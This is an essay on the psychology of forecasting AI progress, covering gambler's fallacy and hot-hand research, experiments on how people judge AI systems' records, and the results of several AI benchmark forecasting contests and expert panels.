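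An older experiment suggests the same thing. In 1961 the psychologist Ward Edwards had 120 air force trainees predict each item in a series of 1,000 signals without telling them how he generated the signals. By Edwards's account, the trainees showed the gambler's fallacy in the first 200 trials, expecting streaks to end, and the opposite pattern in the last 600, expecting streaks to continue. Rabin finds these data hard to interpret, partly because trainees who did not know the process had good reason to keep learning about it.

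Rao and Hastie describe the overall evidence that people switch between expecting a streak to continue and expecting it to end as suggestive, and clearest for streaks of more than ten. Their own experiments used shorter streaks and mostly showed no switch. People forecasting AI will rarely see more than ten comparable results in a row, so the switch may matter less in practice than the theory implies.

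Whether people expect a streak to end may also depend on whether the results come from the same source. In an experiment by Gold and Hester, described by Rabin and Vayanos, people learned a coin's recent tosses and then bet on either that coin or a new one. They strongly expected a reversal from the old coin but only weakly from the new one. If people see each new AI model as a new coin, a run of record-breaking models should make them expect a failure less strongly than a run from a single model would. But bettors at dog races avoid a starting position that has just produced a winner, even when a different dog will run from it. So people can evidently expect luck to even out across different dogs, and perhaps across different AI models.

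### Weak news and strong news

These theories concern the order of results. Two other findings suggest that people adjust too little for the quality of each piece of news.

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had people watch draws of red and blue balls and judge whether the source had switched from mostly red to mostly blue. Participants knew how often switches happened and how much the colour mixes of the two sources differed. They overreacted when the signals were noisy and the setting was stable, and underreacted when the signals were clear and the setting was unstable. Massey and Wu suggest that people attend mainly to the signal and neglect the system that produces it.

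To see how much the system should matter, suppose a source is mostly red and has a 2% chance of having just switched to mostly blue. If blue balls make up 40% of draws before a switch and 60% after it, drawing one blue ball should raise the probability of a switch from 2% to only 3%. If the chance of a switch is 20% and the shares are 10% and 90%, one blue ball should raise it to 69%. A person who watches mainly the colour might say 20% in the first case, which is much too high, and 50% in the second, which is much too low.

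For AI, the first case resembles a minor release in a period of steady progress. If a model gains two points on a familiar benchmark, a gain that could easily come from a different choice of prompts, the finding predicts that people will make too much of it. The second case resembles a major jump on many tests at once, at a time when new training methods keep appearing. The finding predicts that people will then be too slow to accept that the trend has changed.

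Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's result also predicts both overreaction and underreaction, but from the strength of the signal rather than the stability of the setting. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving by some date. A minor release that is 11/9 times as likely if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't should move the forecast to 55%. A breakthrough that is 19 times as likely should move it to 95%. A forecaster who can't judge signal strength well and treats both as 3 times as likely would go to 75% each time, overreacting to the minor release and underreacting to the breakthrough.

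The two findings can lead to different predictions when a major jump follows a long quiet period. In the example with the balls, a clear signal (90% against 10%) in a stable setting (a 2% chance of a switch) should raise the probability of a switch to about 16%. A person who neglects the setting will probably go well above that, even though the signal is strong. So Massey and Wu's account allows for overreaction to a sudden leap, while a rule based on signal strength alone does not. Testing this on real AI forecasts would require rating each release's strength and the period's stability before seeing how forecasters responded, and people who follow AI often disagree about both.

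### Can the gambler's fallacy be rational?

In Rabin's models, people start from a mistaken belief and reason correctly from it. The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024) that this doesn't explain why people hold that belief. He argues that a perfectly rational person with limited data or limited memory would often expect reversals too.

Dorst's reasoner doesn't know which of three kinds of process is producing the outcomes. A "Steady" process has the same chance of each outcome every time. A "Switchy" process, such as dealing cards from a deck without replacement, tends to end its streaks, and a "Sticky" one, such as a basketball player gaining confidence from scoring, tends to extend them. The forecast after a streak is an average over the three possibilities, so anyone who thinks Switchy is more likely than Sticky should expect a reversal.

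Small sets of results from a Steady process can favour Switchy more often than Sticky. Suppose that after two or more identical results, the chance of another repeat is 30% if the process is Switchy and 70% if it is Sticky, and that otherwise the next result is 50:50. Four tosses of a fair coin can come out in 16 equally likely ways. Six of them, including HHTT and HTTH, favour Switchy over Sticky, four, including HHHH, favour Sticky, and the other six favour neither. People who each saw one set of four tosses would therefore lean towards Switchy more often than towards Sticky.

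The minority that leans towards Sticky can have strong evidence, since HHHH is more than five times as likely under Sticky as under Switchy. Someone who starts out equally confident in Sticky, Switchy and Steady should put the chance of another tail at about 45% after seeing HHTT, and the chance of another head at about 60% after seeing HHHH. People are known to expect reversal after a short streak and continuation after a long one, and here neither expectation is an error. With only four tosses, Switchy's average advantage over Sticky is less than one percentage point. Dorst's argument depends on longer sequences, and on people who forget much of what they have seen and so never learn that the process is Steady.

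The gambler's fallacy is not a simple mistake that schooling removes, which supports Dorst's view. The studies he reviews found that infants expect streaks to continue, while the expectation of reversal appears in primary school and peaks among college students. People also revert to expecting continuation when they are short of time.

The argument is less convincing for coins. Dorst answers the objection that everyone knows coin tosses are independent by noting that a tossed and caught coin lands on the side that started face up about 51% of the time. But a one-point bias, which can favour a repeat as easily as a reversal, doesn't justify giving heads a 30% chance after three heads. Bradley's participants are also a problem for the argument, because a person with coherent beliefs, however uncertain, can't think the next toss is both more and less likely to be heads than tails. The participants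 may not have believed the instructions, though, and many people rush through online studies.

In lotteries, the mistake can persist even though players have money at stake and can look up past draws. Winners of New Jersey's daily three-digit game share a fixed fraction of the money bet, so a number pays more when fewer people bet on it. Rabin cites data in which numbers that won again within a week paid $349 on average, compared with $260 for numbers that had not won for at least eight weeks. Only eight winning numbers repeated within a week, but payouts were also above $300 for numbers that had won two to eight weeks earlier.

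Dorst's defence suits AI forecasts better than it suits lotteries, because nobody knows for certain how AI results depend on one another. Expecting a pause after several strong releases is not a fallacy if the forecaster can name something that is running out, such as untapped training data. But the argument from limited memory is weaker here, since old benchmark scores are easy to find. The tilt towards Switchy arises when the true process is Steady, whereas a forecaster who studies the record of a consistently improving technology should soon find evidence of persistence.

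Incidents are closer to Dorst's case. A serious accident could make the next one less likely by leading companies to take more care, or more likely by revealing a weakness that others exploit. Someone who knows of only a few past incidents can reasonably give weight to both possibilities.

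## Do people expect an AI system's successes and failures to repeat?

People who see an AI system succeed most of the time generally expect it to succeed again, and they treat its record much like a human forecaster's. They seem to care much less about whether the successes came early or late. The most direct evidence is an experiment by Herold and colleagues, in which people saw eight outcomes and decided whether to count on a success next.

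To produce the AI sequences, the researchers told ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether a share's price had risen or fallen on each of five consecutive trading days and asked which way it would move on the sixth. They repeated this with other shares and dates. The human sequences came from a separate group of people who did the same task. For the dice sequences, a computer picked a threshold, simulated a series of rolls and counted each roll above the threshold as a success.

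Each participant in the main experiment then saw all 24 sequences under one label (AI, human or dice), so the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the label. They picked one of each participant's answers at random and paid £0.75 if it was right.

The researchers paired each sequence with its reverse and with a version that exchanged successes and failures. For example, a system that failed only its second and fourth tests became one that passed only those two. They compared each person's answers within these pairs so that a participant's general optimism could not distort the result. As planned, they dropped the fastest 5% and the slowest 5% of participants, which left 810 of 900: 274 who saw the AI label, 261 the human label and 275 the dice label.

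| Average result | AI | Human | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of "count on" answers when most outcomes were successes | +0.56 | +0.61 | +0.30 |
| Change when the successes came late instead of early | about 0 | about 0 | −0.14 |
| Chose AI for a final round after feedback that tended to be bad | 47% | 88% | 84% |
| Chose AI for a final round after feedback that tended to be good | 65% | 75% | 79% |

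### Reactions to the success rate

In the first row of the table, a person who always predicted the more common past outcome would score 1, and a person who ignored past outcomes would score 0. The researchers estimate that people who saw the AI or human label expected a success a little over 20% of the time after mostly failures and about 80% of the time after mostly successes. With dice, the figure rose only from about 40% to about 65%.

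Participants probably reacted too weakly to the dice. They knew that the threshold stayed the same within each sequence but not what it was, so past rolls helped predict the next one. If all six thresholds were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would imply a 70% chance of another success, and two in eight would imply 30%. Someone who worked this out would have scored 1. Participants who did better on tests of numeracy and reasoning reacted to the dice about as strongly as others did to AI, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

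It is harder to say whether people reacted correctly to the AI's record. Someone who knows only the last five days' price movements can probably predict the sixth little better than chance, so even six correct predictions out of eight may be mostly luck. But participants could answer only yes or no, so someone who put the chance of success at 51% should have given the same answer as someone who put it at 95%. The score of 0.56 shows how often the record moved people across 50%, not how far it moved their beliefs. Herold and colleagues did not measure whether those beliefs were correct, so the score could reflect overreaction, underreaction or neither.

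Whether people appear to treat AI and human records differently depends on the statistical method. In a test that gave each participant a single score, the gap between 0.56 and 0.61 was not significant. In a regression on all 19,440 answers, people reacted significantly more strongly to the human record. The researchers rely on the regression to conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", between a person and a random device.

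The simple test deserves more weight than the regression on this point. The regression allows some people to be more willing than others to count on a success, but it assumes that everyone who saw the same label reacted equally strongly to the success rate. If they didn't, 24 answers from one person contain less information than the regression assumes, and it overstates how certain a small gap is.

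The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. *Belief reactions to sequential AI predictions* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), the preregistered plan, calculates that 300 people per label would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if a random person from one group reacted more strongly than a random person from the other about 57% of the time. The experiment could easily miss a smaller difference.

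### Reactions to the order

For the second row of the table, Herold and colleagues used the 16 sequences that had a run of at least four identical outcomes at one end. A positive score would suggest recency bias or hot-hand belief, and a negative one the gambler's fallacy. The score of −0.14 for dice shows a clear error in judgment, because the rolls were independent. It also fits the account that people expect streaks to reverse when they come from chance devices but not when they come from people.

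The AI and human scores were both close to zero and did not differ significantly. In the regression, however, late successes by an AI reduced the odds that people would count on another success by about 18%, which would lower an 80% chance to about 77%. The effect was stronger in sequences made up mostly of successes, where a closing run of successes cut the odds by about a third. Most people still counted on a success in those cases, so the average score hardly changed. In an unplanned analysis, the tendency to expect a reversal appeared mainly among people with lower scores on the reasoning tests.

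These results show no sign of recency bias, and perhaps a slight gambler's fallacy. Ignoring the order of successes and failures was roughly correct, because participants who saw the AI label knew that a single model had made all the predictions in a sequence. The experiment does not show how much weight people give to the latest of several AI releases.

Two other features of the experiment limit how far the finding generalizes. Participants had only eight outcomes to consider at a time, while someone who follows AI for years may forget older outcomes. No sequence contained a streak longer than five, so the experiment could not test the theory that people come to expect very long streaks to continue.

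### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its errors

After the 24 sequences, participants learned how many answers they had got right. The researchers had arranged for the most popular answers to be usually right for one group, made up of half the participants, and usually wrong for the other. They could do this without deceiving anyone because many sequences had occurred more than once in their data, sometimes before a success and sometimes before a failure, which let them choose which ninth outcome to use. Among people who had seen AI or human predictions, the median score was 18 out of 24 in the first group and 7 in the second.

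Participants then chose whether an AI model or a human would supply one last sequence. Those in the lucky half were more likely to stay with the source they had seen. Among people who had watched AI, 65% of the lucky half stayed, compared with 47% of the unlucky half. Among people who had watched humans, the figures were 25% and 12%. The two gaps were not significantly different, so feedback about participants' own accuracy affected loyalty to AI and to humans similarly.

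The difference was larger between people who had watched AI and people who had not. Across both kinds of feedback, about 82% of the dice group chose AI for the last round, compared with only 57% of those who had seen 24 AI sequences. Participants may have lost confidence in AI because those sequences contained as many failures as successes, and they may also have wanted to try something new. But people who had seen human predictions chose a human about as often as the dice group did, roughly 18% of the time, which suggests that curiosity is not the whole explanation. That share had little room to fall, however, because so few people in either group chose a human.

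Losing confidence in an AI system after seeing it make mistakes would be an example of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as the success of business school students and the number of airline passengers from each US state. Some participants first saw a statistical algorithm's predictions, some saw a human's, and some saw both or neither. They then chose whose predictions to use. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

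People who expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and humans to make mistakes can rationally lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human after the same error. Someone with high expectations should change their forecast more after an error than after a success. Suppose a forecaster's belief in a system is equivalent to having seen eight successes and two failures, which gives an 80% chance of success. One more success raises the forecast to 82%, while one failure lowers it to 73%. But high expectations can't justify choosing a forecaster that has just performed worse.

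In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. Herold and colleagues note that this tends to happen when people see the algorithm as competent or the task as objective. Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are compatible if people start with high expectations of an algorithm and lose them when they see it fail. The dice group, who strongly favoured AI before seeing its predictions, fit that pattern. But people who had seen AI fail were not reluctant to count on its next prediction. In the first stage, they counted on a success in about half of the sequences, as did people who saw the human label. Any aversion therefore affected which source people preferred, not how they interpreted a given record.

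### When one result changes expectations about other tasks

A new AI model is usually released with results on a limited number of tests, and people have to guess how it will do on everything else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of such guesses. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

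For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when they would. Across 10,000 random pairs, its average predicted chance that people would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This asymmetry could also be rational for people who expect the AI system to be right most of the time.

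They also found that a stronger model can mislead people more. They scored eight models on how well each one's answers matched what people would likely expect. GPT-4 scored best when they assumed that users would rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It scored worst when they assumed that users needed to be 99% sure, which penalised misplaced confidence much more heavily. Apparently, seeing GPT-4 do something well led people to expect too much of it elsewhere. The differences at the 99% level were small, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model, and the expectations were predicted by the model trained for that purpose.

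How hard a task is for humans seems to be one of the main cues people use to forecast AI performance. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI. In one experiment, 911 people tried school mathematics problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. For each 10-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, forecasts fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person. But a problem's difficulty for humans had no relation to whether this version of ChatGPT solved it.

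The same assumption affected how people learned from a single result. Participants forecast ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved another problem, and forecast again. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised forecasts more than seeing it solve an easy one, by about 13 points if the estimates hold across the whole range of difficulty. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them more than seeing it fail a hard one, by about 5 points.

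These reactions would make sense if ChatGPT were a student. A student who solves a very hard problem can probably solve most others, while one who fails an easy problem probably can't solve hard ones. Both inferences can be wrong for a system whose strengths differ from ours. Participants had no way to know this in advance, so their first guesses were reasonable, though wrong. It is more worrying that many people kept reasoning this way after seeing plenty of evidence against it.

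In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI system should attempt a problem. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and only 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use people for blue problems and AI for green. After 60 rounds with feedback, participants made a final choice for each colour. When the AI system had a name and a human-like style, 55% found the best policy and 34% chose AI for both colours. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose AI for both. After seeing AI's clear advantage on the green problems, some people apparently expected it to do better on the blue ones too, and the human-like presentation made this more common.

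People's expectations depend on the kind of error as well as the difficulty of the task. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, about 900 current or expecting parents saw real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. Others were mistakes a person would be unlikely to make, such as answering the same question with advice about baby food. The stranger errors reduced people's confidence in the chatbot 80% more than the understandable ones. Of the parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were useful.

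More recent evidence suggests that these effects are not always large enough to change what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win $0.50 for each success. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more.

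The result doesn't rule out human projection, because the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about $0.05. A survey of how useful participants expected AI to be did show a significant effect of difficulty. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors if the errors were on simple diagrams. This might mean people who follow AI have learned to expect uneven abilities, which researchers call a "jagged frontier". If so, human projection could be weaker among committed AI forecasters than among the general public.

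Experience may not remove the problem entirely, because AI seems harder to predict than people. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted generative AI's choices.

### How quickly people revise their forecasts

The bids for the diagram tool also give a rough idea of how much people learn from a tool's past results. Bids averaged $0.27 when the tool had made one error in ten examples, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. Someone who cares only about average winnings would bid $0.50 multiplied by their estimate of the chance of success, so these bids imply forecasts of 54%, 48% and 42%. The implied forecast fell by only 12 points across the three groups, while the tool's success rate in the examples fell by 40.

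A rational person would show the same 12-point gap if their starting belief carried as much weight as about 23 earlier attempts, so the gap looks like underreaction but may not be. The bids may also reflect risk aversion, or participants' doubts about their ability to write instructions for the tool. Researchers can't distinguish underreaction from a firm starting belief without knowing how firm that belief was.

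In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people expect a single success or failure to change their estimate of an AI assistant's accuracy. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was scripted to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Before each task, participants estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct, then what their estimate would be if it got that answer right and if it got it wrong. Someone who says 60% now, 64% after a success and 55% after a failure is updating as if they had already seen ten attempts.

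Participants then went through ten rounds of each task, learning the correct answer and giving a new forecast each time. Their forecasts moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied given how firmly they held their starting beliefs. In the example, a success would raise the forecast from 60% to about 62% instead of 64%. The estimate stayed close to half when Biswas and colleagues changed their rules for excluding inconsistent answers. But noise in the hypothetical answers would lower the estimate, so the real shortfall may be smaller.

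Such slow revision seems inconsistent with a general tendency to overreact to each new AI result. But the estimate pools successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether people react more strongly to failures. It also doesn't show why revision is slow. People might raise their forecasts too little after a success because they think a failure is due, or because they aren't paying much attention.

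Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A participant whose forecast was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That standard seems too strict, because someone who doesn't know how an assistant's accuracy varies can reasonably take its accuracy on grammar as weak evidence of its accuracy on travel planning. In this experiment, though, the inference was misleading. Someone who had just watched the assistant get seven out of ten grammar questions wrong would tend to start too low on the picture questions, where it was right nine times out of ten, and would then correct the forecast about half as fast as they should.

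## Have forecasters reacted too little to gains on AI benchmarks?

Since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated gains on AI benchmarks. This doesn't prove that they reacted too little to new results, because they may have started from a bad estimate before any news arrived, or the test may have changed. Comparing forecasts of the same score from before and after a surprising result gives better evidence, but only a few contests and surveys allow this.

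### The first contests

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prizes were $5,000 per benchmark. The two benchmarks that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

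When the forecasting contest began, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the best system scored 68%. Forecasters had considered results that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than they predicted in video recognition and somewhat slower in classifying images altered to fool the system.

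The 50.3% score on MATH came from Minerva, a model that Google announced on the day the question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. But other forecasts from around the same time suggest that the miss wasn't only bad luck. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance to anything above 50%, and a system reached that level four years early. Samotsvety's software let them state as wide a range as they liked, whereas Hypermind's limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express.

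A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a base rate that might have helped. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction.

Others thought that forecasters should not change their views much after underestimating progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. One commenter on *personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* pointed out that an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. The objection was fair, since both scores rose because of better language models, so the two misses were close to a single surprise. But the Metaculus analysis is less relevant here because its questions covered much more than benchmarks.

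*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated AI benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto checked where each true value fell within the forecast's range. If forecasts are unbiased, true values should fall above the median about as often as below it. Prieto found no evidence of bias across the 69 questions as a whole, because the two errors offset each other.

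Some of those other measures have little to do with AI capability. One was the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. So the earlier finding of excessive optimism was a poor reason to discount the misses on MATH and MMLU.

### Who learned from the first surprise

In July 2022, after the first results, Steinhardt published forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The actual best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares these scores with several groups' predictions. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better.

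Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their range. In July 2022 their median MMLU forecast for the following June was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. The forecasters could have read this objection, since the question stayed open for another month.

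This looks like underreaction, but the explanation may be more mundane. One participant in the contest thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed than others, and that the site's display of current scores pulled their forecasts down. Another reader wondered whether the median still included forecasts entered in 2021 and never revised.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether generalists had taken the news into account took place that same summer and autumn. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, took 169 superforecasters and subject specialists through four stages of forecasting and debate over four months. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants last revised their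 forecasts on 31 October 2022.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its existential risk tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. These included questions about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

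| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes were better than the groups expected, but they were not independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. An event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so the table alone can't show that the superforecasters' probabilities were unreasonable in 2022.

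The superforecasters' revisions are stronger evidence of underreaction. In the first stage, around July, they thought there was only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt concluded that they had missed this news, perhaps because they ran short of time. By October they had raised their forecasts considerably, but they still gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that developers reached. They revised upwards and the result was higher still, which is a sign of underreaction in the error-on-revision test. Some participants had warned against this in writing, one of them citing Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

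Metaculus forecasters may have been slow to update on the Olympiad too. When Steinhardt published the first results in 2022, a mathematician commented that the site's expected date for an AI gold medal had hardly moved after the jump in MATH scores. Few people were forecasting that question, so it may have received little attention.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. This is limited evidence about forecasts of AI progress, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. On the MATH benchmark, a no-change forecast made in autumn 2022 would have been 50%, but the record passed 69% by the following June.

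Participants overestimated progress on some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A general reluctance to forecast change would not produce this pattern.

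### The AI Digest survey of 2025

People who follow AI closely did better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where five benchmarks and several real-world measures would stand at the end of that year. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the tournament's superforecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts with the outcomes.

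| Question | Value at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
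| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On every benchmark, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been, even one that started from the later score. Among the benchmarks, the median forecast missed by the most on Cybench, where it predicted a rise of 27 points and scores rose by 47. Some respondents argued that the test was hard but didn't consider how fast scores were already rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

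The change in starting values in the table came from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open, which makes the survey a natural experiment on how forecasts respond to a surprise. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. So the median rose by about 40% of the final result, and roughly a quarter of that increase was too much. The overall median forecast of 40% was accurate partly by luck, since it combines early answers that were too low with later ones that were too high.

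The two medians come mostly from different people. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 participants who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it, and the later group may have differed in other ways. OpenAI measured o3's score at about 24%, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, measured at most 18.7%. Respondents who relied on OpenAI's figure would therefore have forecast slightly too high even if they had reacted to it perfectly.

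The Epoch AI article's writer admits to the same mistake. In May 2025, the writer expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a defensible forecast. The writer now attributes part of the error to giving o3 too much weight.

Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores climb quickly once a benchmark enters the steep part of its curve, and that companies were training models to do well on this test. Both arguments were sensible, but progress slowed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finished 41st and 16th of 413, and each did worst, relative to other forecasters, on RE-Bench, where both were too optimistic.

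Revenue was the largest underestimate. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from the correct base would have given about $19 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

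Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They put it at only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Forecasters had mostly doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training.

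About a third of respondents gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The result fell within that range for 87% of them on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 77% on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue. So this group's uncertainty was about right on most benchmarks.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Later forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists, along with about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The institute published its findings on the persuasion tournament in September 2025, so panellists could have learned from them.

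The first clear result suggests that forecasters had learned too little from earlier gains. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

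That comparison makes the experts look worse than they were. According to a note under the article, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four earlier leaders had each solved one and had solved three different problems between them. Luck matters a great deal on such a short test, and the question resolves on the best score of any model. If ten models each had a 14% chance of solving each problem, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would solve five or more would be about 39%. Forecasters should have allowed for this effect of taking the best score.

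In spring 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

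The year-end record can't be lower than that figure unless METR revises it, so the public's median was already too low by May. Experts had allowed for only 18 more minutes of progress in the remaining seven months. All three groups had predicted that the record would at least double in eight months, so they did foresee improvement, but they expected it to take until December.

The panel's forecasts for mathematics have held up less well. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts who gave low figures noted that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years and doubted that current AI could produce new concepts.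 Those who gave high figures cited the Olympiad gold medals and a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was the second Millennium problem anyone had solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

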